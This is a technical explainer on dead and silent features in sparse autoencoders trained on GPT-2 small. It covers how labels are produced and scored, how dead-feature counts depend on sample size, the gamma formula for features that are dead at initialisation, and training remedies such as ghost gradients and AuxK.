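# Dead and silent features in GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for automated labelling

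## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how does it get its label?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one. A language model such as GPT-2 represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number in that list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few items, called features, chosen from many thousands. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a phrase, a subject or a punctuation pattern. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so automated pipelines give each one a short description, called its label, based on the texts it responds to.

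Many features don't respond to any text in a given test set. Some of these never respond to any input. Others respond only rarely, respond to something narrower than their label suggests, or have the wrong label. Telling these cases apart depends on what counts as a response and how the label was produced, so this section explains those first.

### GPT-2 small and its residual stream

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next token in a text from all the tokens before it. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters arranged in 12 layers, or blocks, and carries a vector of 768 numbers for each token from the first block to the last.

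That running vector is the residual stream. Each block computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in detail. The attention step in each block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "not" depends on whether "did" or "why" comes before it. A feature can therefore fire on one "not" and stay inactive on another.

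GPT-2 small is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, but people still use it constantly, partly because so many others have. Joseph Bloom, who trained the most widely used set of autoencoders for it, called it a "prototypical object of study" in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). It also takes little compute to run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), ran 300 prompts through the model and recorded the features of one of Bloom's autoencoders in about ten minutes on a laptop. With so little compute needed, a researcher can also train many autoencoders and compare them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports eight for a single layer, from 768 features up to 98,304.

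### What the autoencoder computes

The basic design has two lines of arithmetic, given here in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's own autoencoders for GPT-2:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. x is the vector of 768 numbers that GPT-2 holds for one token, and b_pre is a learned vector of the same length that the encoder subtracts from x to centre it. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, each row being a direction in the 768-dimensional space. Multiplying the centred vector by this matrix gives one number per feature, which measures how far the vector points in that feature's direction. The encoder then adds b_enc, a separate constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result is z, the list of feature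 activations, most of which are zero.

The second line is the decoder. W_dec has one column per feature, again a direction in the same space. The decoder scales each column by that feature's activation, sums the results and adds b_pre back, which yields x̂, an approximate copy of x. A feature is thus one slot in z together with two directions, one for reading activations and one for writing them back. (Gao and colleagues say "latent" where most others say "feature".)

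A feature fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. In a ReLU autoencoder, this happens when the token's score along the feature's direction exceeds a fixed threshold. If the feature's constant in b_enc is −2.4, the threshold is 2.4. A token that scores 3.0 gives an activation of 0.6, while a token that scores 2.0 gives zero, as does a token unrelated to the feature. So when someone writes a text to make a feature fire and it doesn't, the zero activations don't show how close the text came.

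A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping most activations at zero. Bloom's autoencoders minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. This penalty drives most activations to zero but also shrinks the rest. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty and instead keeps only the k largest activations on each token, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), so the designer sets the sparsity directly by choosing k.

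TopK also changes when a feature is silent. There is no fixed threshold, and a feature is active on a token only if its score is among the k highest. A feature with a fairly high score is therefore still silent if at least k others score higher.

A feature's firing rate, also called its density, is the share of tokens in a specified corpus on which it fires. L0 is the average number of features that fire per token. L0 equals the sum of all the features' firing rates, so an autoencoder's average firing rate is its L0 divided by its number of features.

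In the eight autoencoders of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, L0 stays between 35 and 44, although the largest has 128 times as many features as the smallest. The average feature therefore fires less often in the larger autoencoders. Dividing the published L0 values by the number of features gives a rate of about one token in 22 for the smallest autoencoder and one in 2,240 for the largest.

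### The two public releases

Bloom released twelve autoencoders, numbered 0 to 11, one for the residual stream at the input to each block. Each has 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the stream. He trained each on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The reconstructions are good but imperfect. Substituting them for the real activations raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. L0 ranges from about 12 active features per token at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9.

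Some of these features have an obvious subject. Bloom shows one at layer 5 that appears to fire on short passages of thanks or apology.

OpenAI's release covers more of the model, with TopK autoencoders for several locations inside every layer, including the residual stream. They come in two sizes, 32K (32,768 features) and 128K (131,072). Gao and colleagues concentrated on layer 8, trained on stretches of 64 tokens, and rescaled every input vector to the same length before encoding it. Most of the features they looked at seemed interpretable, though not all concern a topic. One fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern, and another fires on text inside quotation marks, especially two nested sets.

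The same layer number refers to different activations in the two releases. Bloom's layer 8 is the residual stream as it enters block 8. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in both releases, lists OpenAI's layer 8 residual-stream autoencoder as taking the stream as it leaves that block, which is the location Bloom numbers 9.

The table lists the sizes. The L0 of Bloom's autoencoder was measured. For the TopK autoencoders, L0 equals k, which is 32 here. Gao and colleagues used that value at both sizes. The last column is calculated from the other two.

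| Autoencoder | Features | L0 | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, layer 8 | 24,576 | 65.5 | 1 token in 375 |
| OpenAI 32K, k = 32 | 32,768 | 32 | 1 token in 1,024 |
| OpenAI 128K, k = 32 | 131,072 | 32 | 1 token in 4,096 |

The typical feature fires less often than these averages, because a few features fire very often and pull the average up. The densest feature in OpenAI's layer 8 autoencoders fires on roughly 40% of tokens, and it fires more often later in a passage. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing rate follows an approximately bell-shaped curve, so the rates themselves have a long upper tail and most features lie below the average. Bloom's rule of thumb is that most features in a healthy autoencoder fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. He considers features that fire on more than one token in 100 too dense and generally uninterpretable.

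### How a pipeline writes a label

Training gives each feature an index, such as 23,169, and two directions, but no name. Someone then has to work out what the feature represents, usually in four steps.

The pipeline first runs a large body of text through the language model and the autoencoder and records where each feature fires and how strongly. For Bloom's features, Neuronpedia uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, or about 3.1 million tokens. (The autoencoder also has 24,576 features, but the match has no significance.) Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their pipeline for larger models over 10 million tokens. The size of the sample limits what the pipeline can find. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in Neuronpedia's sample, and a feature that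 never fires there can't be labelled because the pipeline has no examples of it.

Next the pipeline selects activating examples, the passages on which the feature fired. The simplest method is to keep those with the strongest activations. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open research group, found on OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders that labels based only on the top examples did worse in tests than labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The strongest examples tend to resemble one another, so a label that fits them may not fit the passages where the feature fired weakly. But Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across the range sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

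A language model then reads the examples and writes the label. In early work, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of tokens, each with its activation. EleutherAI instead left the passages as ordinary text and marked the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly. In one set of examples the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so "idioms" is an obvious label. Paulo and colleagues showed their model 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature. They expected such short passages to work poorly for features that depend on a longer context, and left those features for later work. Their labels cost about $200 per million features, which is low enough to consider labelling every feature.

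The last step is to score the label. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which a language model sees only the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations. Simulation is slow, and researchers now often use faster tests instead. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks out those on which a feature with this label should fire. EleutherAI drew 50 activating passages for each feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and mixed them with 20 random passages on which the feature did not fire. In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. EleutherAI found that the average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61, so the faster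 tests agree fairly well with simulation but are not interchangeable with it.

All three tests use passages on which the feature's activations are already known. In generation scoring, a language model instead writes new passages from the label, and the score is the number of them on which the feature fires. Of the scoring methods described here, this is the closest to a person reading a label and writing a sentence to test it.

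### A feature page

Feature 23,169 of Bloom's layer 7 autoencoder is an ordinary feature. Its Neuronpedia page labels it 'sentences with the phrase "did not"', which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from a list of tokens and activations. The page also lists the tokens that the feature's writing direction makes more likely to come next. "Necessarily" is first, followed closely by "formally", "officially" and "disclose". All of these follow naturally after "did not", so the feature's effect on the next token fits the label.

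The feature has a density of 0.186%, meaning that it fires on about one token in 538. This is slightly below the layer's average of one in 429, but above the range Bloom expects for most features of a good autoencoder. If the density was calculated from the same 3.1 million tokens as the rest of the page, the feature fired on about 5,850 of them. Yet a 2025 version of the page shows the notice "No Known Activations". The notice cannot mean that the feature never fires, and presumably means that no examples were stored. It is therefore poor evidence that a feature is dead.

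The page also has a much broader label from GPT-4o mini, "negations or statements about non-confirmation". "The ministry refused to confirm the report" is a fair test sentence for this second label but irrelevant to the first. If the feature did not activate on that sentence, this would suggest a problem under the second label but not under the first.

Labels can also be too narrow. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a layer 8 feature that GPT-4o mini had labelled as references to cryptographic keys, with an average label score of 96 out of 100. The feature also fired strongly in their prompts where one person hands "the keys" to another.

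## What counts as a dead feature, and how many does GPT-2 have?

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, strictly define a dead feature as one that activates on no input at all. Running texts through the model can't confirm this, because there is always another text to try. In practice, researchers call a feature dead if it doesn't activate on a sample of text, which may be 400,000 tokens long or 50 million. A count of dead features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what sample was used.

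### The criteria in use

Most criteria for calling a feature dead come from training code. A feature that doesn't fire gets no training signal, so it can't improve, and the code needs a rule for when to intervene. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom describes waiting until a feature has gone 5,000 training steps without firing. The amount of text this covers depends on the batch size, which is the number of tokens in one step. At 4,096 tokens a step, it would be about 20 million tokens.

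Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained new autoencoders on GPT-2's layer 7, with the same number of decoder directions as Bloom's (24,576) and the same 300 million training tokens. They waited 100 steps before treating a feature as dead, which is 409,600 tokens at their batch size of 4,096. For Mistral-7B, a much larger model, they waited 1,000 steps. A short window does little harm in training, because a rare feature mistaken for a dead one just gets some training signal it didn't need, but it would be a poor basis for a published count.

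Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, following earlier work at Anthropic. Li (2026) used the same window in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, for autoencoders on Pythia-70M, an open model a little over half the size of GPT-2 small. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a window of 10,000 steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, to give rare features time to fire. The paper also logs the share of features that stay silent within a single batch, but warns that this share is noisy because it often includes rare features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial data instead of text and counted the features that stayed silent over 1 million samples.

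Under other criteria, a feature can fire occasionally and still count as dead. The training code in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets any feature that fired on fewer than 5 of the samples in the last 1,000 steps. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts features as dead if they have zero or near-zero activation across its evaluation batches, with a typical threshold of 10⁻⁴. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests that a feature with a firing rate below 0.01% may count as dead.

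That last threshold can give badly wrong results if someone applies it to GPT-2 unchanged. A feature that fires on one token in 20,000 is healthy by Bloom's rule of thumb, and it would fire about 157 times in the 3.1 million tokens that Neuronpedia uses for his autoencoders, which is plenty for a label. But its firing rate is 0.005%, so it is dead by the review's criterion. In OpenAI's 128K autoencoder, the average feature fires on one token in 4,096, only about two and a half times the threshold, and most features fire less often than the average. A large part of that autoencoder could therefore count as dead while working normally. The review does add that the threshold should change with the setting.

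| Source | A feature is dead if it fires on | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Dalili and Mahdavi, GPT-2 | no token | 100 steps (409,600 tokens) |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, Mistral-7B | no token | 1,000 steps (4.1 million tokens) |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | no sample | 1 million artificial samples |
| Gao and colleagues | no token | 10 million tokens |
| Li | no token | 10 million tokens |
| Bloom | no token | 5,000 steps (20 million tokens at 4,096 a step) |
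| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* | no token, up to a small tolerance | 10,000 steps (10 to 50 million tokens) |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | fewer than 5 samples | 1,000 steps |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | under 0.01% of tokens | no fixed length |

### The rule of three

How much does silence over a window prove? Suppose that a feature fires on a share p of all tokens, and that each token is an independent draw. The feature stays silent on one token with probability 1 − p, and on all of N tokens with probability

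(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

where the approximation holds for small p. Now look for the value of p at which complete silence becomes surprising, say a 5% event. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so p is about 3/N. A feature with a higher firing rate than this would have fired at least once in more than 95 of 100 such samples. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if something has not happened in N independent trials, its rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

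The ceiling is about one token in a million for Neuronpedia's 3.1 million tokens, one in 3.3 million for Gao and colleagues' 10 million tokens, and one in 100 million for the 300 million tokens in Bloom's training set.

Dalili and Mahdavi's 100-step window covers 409,600 tokens and gives a ceiling of one in 137,000, just under the bottom of Bloom's healthy range. Nearly every feature in that range should therefore fire during the window, but much rarer features often won't. A feature that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 66% chance of staying silent throughout.

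A criterion that allows a few firings gives a higher upper bound on the firing rate. For "fewer than 5 firings", the same reasoning gives a bound of about 9/N.

These numbers are upper bounds, not estimates. Over 3.1 million tokens, a feature that fires once in 100 million will nearly always look the same as one that can never fire. The rule also applies to one feature at a time, but an autoencoder has thousands. If a layer had 1,000 features that each fire once in a million tokens, about 43 of them would stay silent throughout Neuronpedia's sample by chance.

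The figure of one in 100 million also depends on the feature staying the same, but every training step changes the directions and thresholds. The figure therefore applies to a feature that stays silent when a finished autoencoder is run over 300 million tokens, not to one that was silent while the autoencoder learned from those tokens.

Sample size also affects theoretical predictions of how many features are dead. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of features in a ReLU autoencoder that are dead before training starts. The formula depends on the number of samples, N, and a ratio, γ, that compares the size of the average activation vector with the size of the variation around it. At γ = 3, it gives 7.8% dead for the 100,000 samples they used and 4.2% for 10 million. Nearly half of the features that look dead on the smaller sample would fire somewhere in the larger one.

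### Dead features that still fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this in autoencoders with 4,096 features, trained on 200 million samples of artificial data. They built the data from 16,384 known concepts, so they knew exactly when each one was present. Dead features became more common in two of the designs when the researchers allowed only about 15 active features per sample. These were BatchTopK, which shares out the active features across a whole batch instead of fixing their number for each sample, and Matryoshka, which trains each of several nested groups of features to reconstruct the input on its own. The dead features were "not entirely" dead, because they still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the window to register.

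These nearly silent features almost certainly didn't stand for rare concepts. The rarest concept in the data appeared in about one sample in 2,000, so a feature that tracked it properly would have fired about 500 times in the test's million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled on a poor solution. But language includes subjects far rarer than one token in 2,000, so a nearly silent feature in GPT-2 could either track a rare subject or result from a poor training solution, and its firing rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

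In these experiments, dead features were not a problem in plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type Bloom trained, as long as the penalty was increased gradually.

Dead features also come back during training. Li trained eight TopK autoencoders on each of two Pythia-70M layers and recorded the dead features at intervals. After 101 million activations, two of the layer 4 autoencoders had five dead features between them, each silent for the previous 10 million activations. After 200 million activations, neither had any, so all five had fired within the previous 10 million. An extra training term that adjusts dead features helped revive them, but "dead" still described only their state at one checkpoint.

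*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines the recovery rate as the share of features silent throughout one window that fire in the next. When this rate is high, most of the features counted as dead either could still fire but didn't during that window, or were revived by later training.

### Why tokens from the same text count for less

The rule of three assumes that each token is an independent trial, which is not true of running text. A feature for chess might fire ten times in a passage about a tournament and not at all in a hundred passages about other subjects. If the first 50 tokens of a passage are about tax law, the next 50 are very unlikely to be about chess, so they add little evidence about the feature.

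Neuronpedia's 3.1 million tokens come as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. For a feature like this, it makes more sense to treat the passage as the trial. By the rule of three, silence in all 24,576 passages means that the feature fires in fewer than about 3 in 24,576 of them, or one in 8,192. To get back to tokens, let m be the average number of firings in a passage where the feature fires at all. The firing rate per token is then below

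(3 / 24,576) × (m / 128) = 3m / N

where N is again the 3.1 million tokens. The ceiling is higher than before by a factor of m. For the chess feature, with m = 10, it rises from one token in a million to one in 105,000, which is almost as high as the bottom of Bloom's healthy range. A feature that fires on a single rare word, and so has an m close to 1, loses very little.

Even this correction isn't enough if several passages come from the same article, because those passages aren't independent either. One remedy is to take a single token from each long passage. Li did this when measuring how changes to one feature affect others, drawing one position from every sequence of 2,048 tokens. Searching for dead features this way would take a lot of text, since a sample of 10 million tokens would require about 20 billion tokens.

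The rule bounds a feature's firing rate only in the kind of text sampled, which for Neuronpedia's pages on Bloom's features is OpenWebText. A feature for the syntax of an obscure programming language could be silent over millions of tokens of web pages and then fire on every line of a file in that language.

### The counts for GPT-2 small

Bloom published the share of live features for each of his twelve autoencoders. The dead counts in this table come from those shares and the 24,576 features per layer. Because the published shares are rounded, each count may be off by about a dozen.

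| Layer | Live features (published) | Dead features (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 4,915 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 4,080 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 4,915 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 3,367 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 565 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 74 |
| 6 to 11 | 100% each | about 0 |

About 17,900 of the 294,912 features are dead, or 6%, but hardly any layer has a rate close to that average. The first four layers hold 96% of the dead features, and the last six hold almost none. In layer 2, one in five features is dead, compared with close to zero in layer 8.

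Bloom's table doesn't give a sample size for these shares, so it isn't clear how long a feature had to stay silent to count as dead. In a finished autoencoder, a single firing establishes that a feature is live, so adding more text to the sample can lower the number of dead features but never raise it. If Bloom measured the finished autoencoders, then whatever sample he used, the features in layers 6 to 11 are 100% live, to within rounding, and layer 2 has at most 4,915 dead ones. Some of those 4,915 might have fired in a longer run.

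Whether a silent feature is likely to be dead depends heavily on the layer. When a feature of Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder doesn't fire on a test text, it is almost never because the feature is dead, but at layer 2 that is a real possibility.

The counts also come from only one training run per layer. Soon after publication, someone pointed out an error in Bloom's code for reviving dead features, and Bloom reported that a corrected version could leave fewer of them. He also came to think that the low counts in the later layers had a lot to do with his cutting the number of features from about 50,000 to 25,000.

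Simon and colleagues used a different design, and their results agree with Bloom's for the middle of the network. They trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on a middle layer of each of many models. The share of dead features was near zero on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They could train an autoencoder with no dead features for every language model they tried. Their comparison between models didn't include GPT-2's first four layers, where nearly all of Bloom's dead features are.

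The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders is less direct. Gao and colleagues say their method leaves few dead features, but their most specific figure comes from a GPT-4 autoencoder, in which 7% of 16 million features were dead by the 10-million-token criterion. Without their two countermeasures, up to 90% of features were dead in some tests. They also cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in which 12 million of 34 million features were live, so about 65% were dead.

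If 7% of the features in the GPT-2 autoencoders were also dead, the 32K version would have about 2,300 dead features and the 128K version about 9,200. The true numbers are probably much lower, because Gao and colleagues found that the dead share grows with the size of the autoencoder, and both GPT-2 versions are less than a hundredth the size of the one for GPT-4.

The criterion is also more likely to count live features as dead in larger autoencoders. With 32 active features per token, the average feature in the 128K autoencoder fires about 2,400 times in 10 million tokens. In an autoencoder of 16 million features with the same setting, the average would be 20. Since most features fire less often than the average, a fair number of live ones could easily fail to fire in 10 million tokens, and the 7% counted as dead may include some of them.

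Li followed the recipe of Gao and colleagues on Pythia-70M, a model closer to GPT-2's size, and also found few dead features. At the end of training, each of the sixteen autoencoders had between 0 and 2, for a total of 13 out of 262,144 features, or 0.005%. This doesn't measure OpenAI's release, because Pythia-70M is a different model and Li's autoencoders are half as wide as OpenAI's smaller one. But taken with the result of Simon and colleagues on GPT-2 itself, it makes a dead share well below 1% the best guess for OpenAI's layer 8 autoencoders.

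Other GPT-2 autoencoders include some trained on the outputs of the model's attention steps and "end-to-end" ones, whose training accounts for how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Bloom's counts and the guess for OpenAI's autoencoders can't be applied to these, because the share of dead features can vary widely between parts of a model, even with the same settings. In the protein model ESM3, for example, Simon and colleagues found that over 80% of features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

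## Why do features die in training, and why do few die in GPT-2?

A sparse autoencoder learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training code computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a small change would have no effect, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. This happens to the weights of a feature that doesn't fire. Suppose the number going into the feature's ReLU, called the pre-activation, is −2.4 on some token. Adjusting the weights might raise it to −2.3, but the ReLU turns both values into zero, so the reconstruction and the loss don't change.

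For feature i on one token, write p_i for the pre-activation and w_i for the feature's row of W_enc. The gradient is then

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂z_i) × 1(p_i > 0) × (x − b_pre)

The middle factor is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. Training combines these gradients over a batch, so a feature that is silent on the whole batch gets a total gradient of zero. The gradient for its entry in b_enc is zero for the same reason, and so is the gradient for its decoder column, which is proportional to the activation z_i. The L1 penalty can't revive the feature, because it only pushes activations down and this one is already at zero.

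A feature that is silent on all the training text therefore keeps its current weights. It can fire again only if something else changes, such as b_pre, which all the features share.

### Two routes to death

Simon and colleagues call a feature "dead-by-ReLU" if its pre-activation is negative on every token, and "dead-by-TopK" if its pre-activation is positive on some tokens but at least k other features score higher on each of those tokens. Features in OpenAI's autoencoders can die either way, but Bloom's autoencoders have no top-k step, so their features can only be dead-by-ReLU.

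In the worst-affected models, most of the dead features were dead before the first training step. Simon and colleagues had expected features to die gradually, as unusual activations distorted the gradients until the encoder broke down.

Their explanation starts from μ, the average of the activation vectors over many tokens. The biases are zero at the start of training, so a feature's pre-activation is just w_i · x, which splits into two parts:

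w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every token, while the second, the signal, varies with the text. For example, one coordinate of the activations might always be close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets a shift of +10 and fires on every token. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires, because the signal is too small to bring it above zero.

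### The formula for dead features

How many features die this way depends on γ, the ratio introduced earlier, which compares the size of the average with the variation around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate and the double bars stand for a vector's length.

Each row of the encoder starts as a random direction of length 1. In d dimensions, the dot product of such a direction with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by √d. The standard deviation is therefore ‖μ‖/√d for the shifts of different features and ‖σ‖/√d for the signals.

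Over N tokens, the largest signal a feature receives is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26. A feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal can't make up for it. The share of such features is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The √d cancels, so the formula applies equally to GPT-2's 768 dimensions and to a model with 4,096.

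In a TopK autoencoder, a feature has to rank among the top k of n features, which is harder than getting above zero. The corresponding formula is Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), an approximation that is accurate only when γ is above about 3. Simon and colleagues mostly used k = 64 and n = 8,192, so t_k is 2.42.

The table gives calculated values for an untrained autoencoder.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a TopK autoencoder, by either route |
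|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula too rough |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

At γ = 1, an autoencoder with Bloom's 24,576 features would start with 0.25 dead features on average. The share of ReLU features that start dead never exceeds 50%, however large γ is, because half of all random directions point towards the average. AlphaFold3, the protein-structure model, has a γ of about 15, and roughly 98% of the features in its TopK autoencoder were dead at the start, as the formula predicts.

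### Does γ predict death in real models?

Simon and colleagues ran the first test on artificial data, where they could set γ by adding a constant to a single coordinate. The share of dead features rose steadily with γ, and for ReLU it closely followed the predicted curve. This is good evidence that the offset causes the deaths, because nothing else changed.

They then measured γ and the initial death rate in 454 layers across 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, and the formula has no parameters fitted to the data. However, a rank correlation only measures how well γ orders the layers by death rate, and only 11 of the 454 layers were from GPT-2.

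The exact percentages are less reliable because the formula assumes normally distributed signals, and in some layers a few tokens produce much larger ones. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal for a sample direction was 8.3 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 under the formula. Signals this large make features with moderately negative shifts fire, and several of these layers had 5 to 15% fewer dead features than predicted.

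Before measuring γ, Simon and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to the same length, because a few very long vectors would otherwise inflate σ. Without that step, GPT-2's γ is 2.5 times lower in the median layer, and for one vision model the correlation between γ and feature death changes sign.

They report a γ below 1 for GPT-2, and no coordinate dominates its activations the way a few do in ESM3 or AlphaFold3. The low γ fits the near-zero death rate of their trained GPT-2 autoencoder, just as AlphaFold3's high γ fits the 72% death rate of its autoencoder.

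Features can also die when nearly all the variation in the activations lies along a few directions, because the features aligned with those directions take the top-k places on every token. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, and 73% of features started out dead even after the researchers had subtracted the average activation. GPT-2 avoids this problem because its variation is spread over the equivalent of about 350 of its 768 dimensions. That is the largest proportion among the 19 models, each measured at its worst layer.

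Layer 11 is a partial exception. In an untrained TopK autoencoder at that layer, 32.7% of features were dead, and subtracting the average reduced this to zero. The TopK formula would need a γ of about 1.5 to give 32.7%, though it is only approximate at such low values. So γ may not be below 1 in every layer of GPT-2, and the offset can matter even in this model.

### Deaths and recoveries during training

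Many features that start out dead later recover without any special treatment. To find out how, Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with γ = 20 and held b_pre fixed in some runs. Features that were dead by TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps whether or not b_pre could change, because the live features' activations shrank and lowered the score needed to reach the top k. Features that were dead by ReLU recovered only if b_pre could change.

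As b_pre approaches μ, it cancels the shift. At a γ of 5 or less, b_pre covered 99% of the distance within about 200,000 steps, but at 30 or more it had covered only 50 to 70% after 2 million. One reason is that the live features learn to reproduce the average much faster than b_pre does, which removes most of the error that was moving b_pre toward μ. At GPT-2's low γ, b_pre has only a short distance to cover.

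Training can also kill features that were alive at the start. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, subtracting the average so that no feature began dead. With the strongest of their four L1 penalties, about 80% of the features died. In tests on artificial data, learning rates that were too high had a similar effect.

The optimiser can also cause features to die. Adam, the standard choice, scales each update using a running record of past gradients, and this record goes out of date when a feature is silent for a long time. If the feature then fires briefly, the update can be large enough to silence it again.

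### What each remedy repairs

Resampling is the oldest of the common remedies. At intervals, the training code gives dead features new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. This can work however the feature died, because it replaces the weights directly, without needing a gradient. But Bloom found that the loss jumped after each resampling and took time to settle. His earlier autoencoders, with about 50,000 features and three rounds of resampling, took 20 hours to train, compared with 3 hours for the smaller ones he released.

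The choice of new weights for dead features probably matters as well. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder whose dead features were given fresh initial weights. About 60% of its features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare features weren't interpretable, and nearly all had almost identical encoder directions. In Anthropic's original, 4% of features were dead and 7% were in the very rare group. The replication suggests its simpler resampling as a possible reason for the difference, but didn't test it.

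Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. The autoencoder runs as usual, leaving some reconstruction error. The training code then runs the dead features alone, with an exponential in place of the ReLU, scales their combined output to half the length of the error, and adds a loss term for the mismatch between the two. Unlike the ReLU, the exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so a feature with a negative pre-activation still gets a gradient. Because the scaled output is always too small, that gradient tends to raise the dead features' pre-activations.

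The error mentioned earlier disabled this part of the method in Bloom's code, which computed the exponential of the ReLU's output instead of the pre-activation. For a dead feature, the ReLU gives 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1, whether the pre-activation is −0.1 or −10. The slope is zero again, so the encoder weights get no gradient, although the decoder column does get one because the feature's output in this extra run is 1 instead of 0. A dead feature in Bloom's training could therefore change the direction it would write without getting any closer to firing. Bloom later ran ablation experiments and concluded that ghost gradients hadn't been working as intended.

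Tom Conerly reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Anthropic's code also had a bug that made it treat every feature as dead at the start of training, and that fixing this made the training loss worse. He called ghost gradients a big improvement in one-layer models but had seen little difference in early experiments on larger ones. In March 2024, Anthropic said that several of its earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully after other changes and bug fixes. By April it used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and less than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training.

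The April recipe raises the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5% of training and starts each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions. A later recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread also sets each feature's constant in b_enc so that the feature fires at a chosen rate from the start, which its developers think is important for avoiding dead features. These measures keep features from dying, so they don't have to be revived.

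To prevent dead features in GPT-2's autoencoders, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also started with matching encoder and decoder directions. To revive features that died anyway, they added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This adds about 10% to the computation. The 90% death rate they saw without either measure was in an autoencoder with 2 million features trained on GPT-2 small. GPT-2's favourable activations therefore don't prevent features from dying when the autoencoder is large enough. With either measure, the number of dead features generally fell during training after an early spike.

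AuxK still applies a ReLU to the dead features, so it gives no gradient to those with negative pre-activations. Simon and colleagues found that it helps indirectly, by preventing new deaths. As the live features' activations shrink and let others into the top k, some features' pre-activations drop below zero, and those features become dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recoveries. AuxK prevented most of these deaths at γ = 20, but hardly any at γ = 30.

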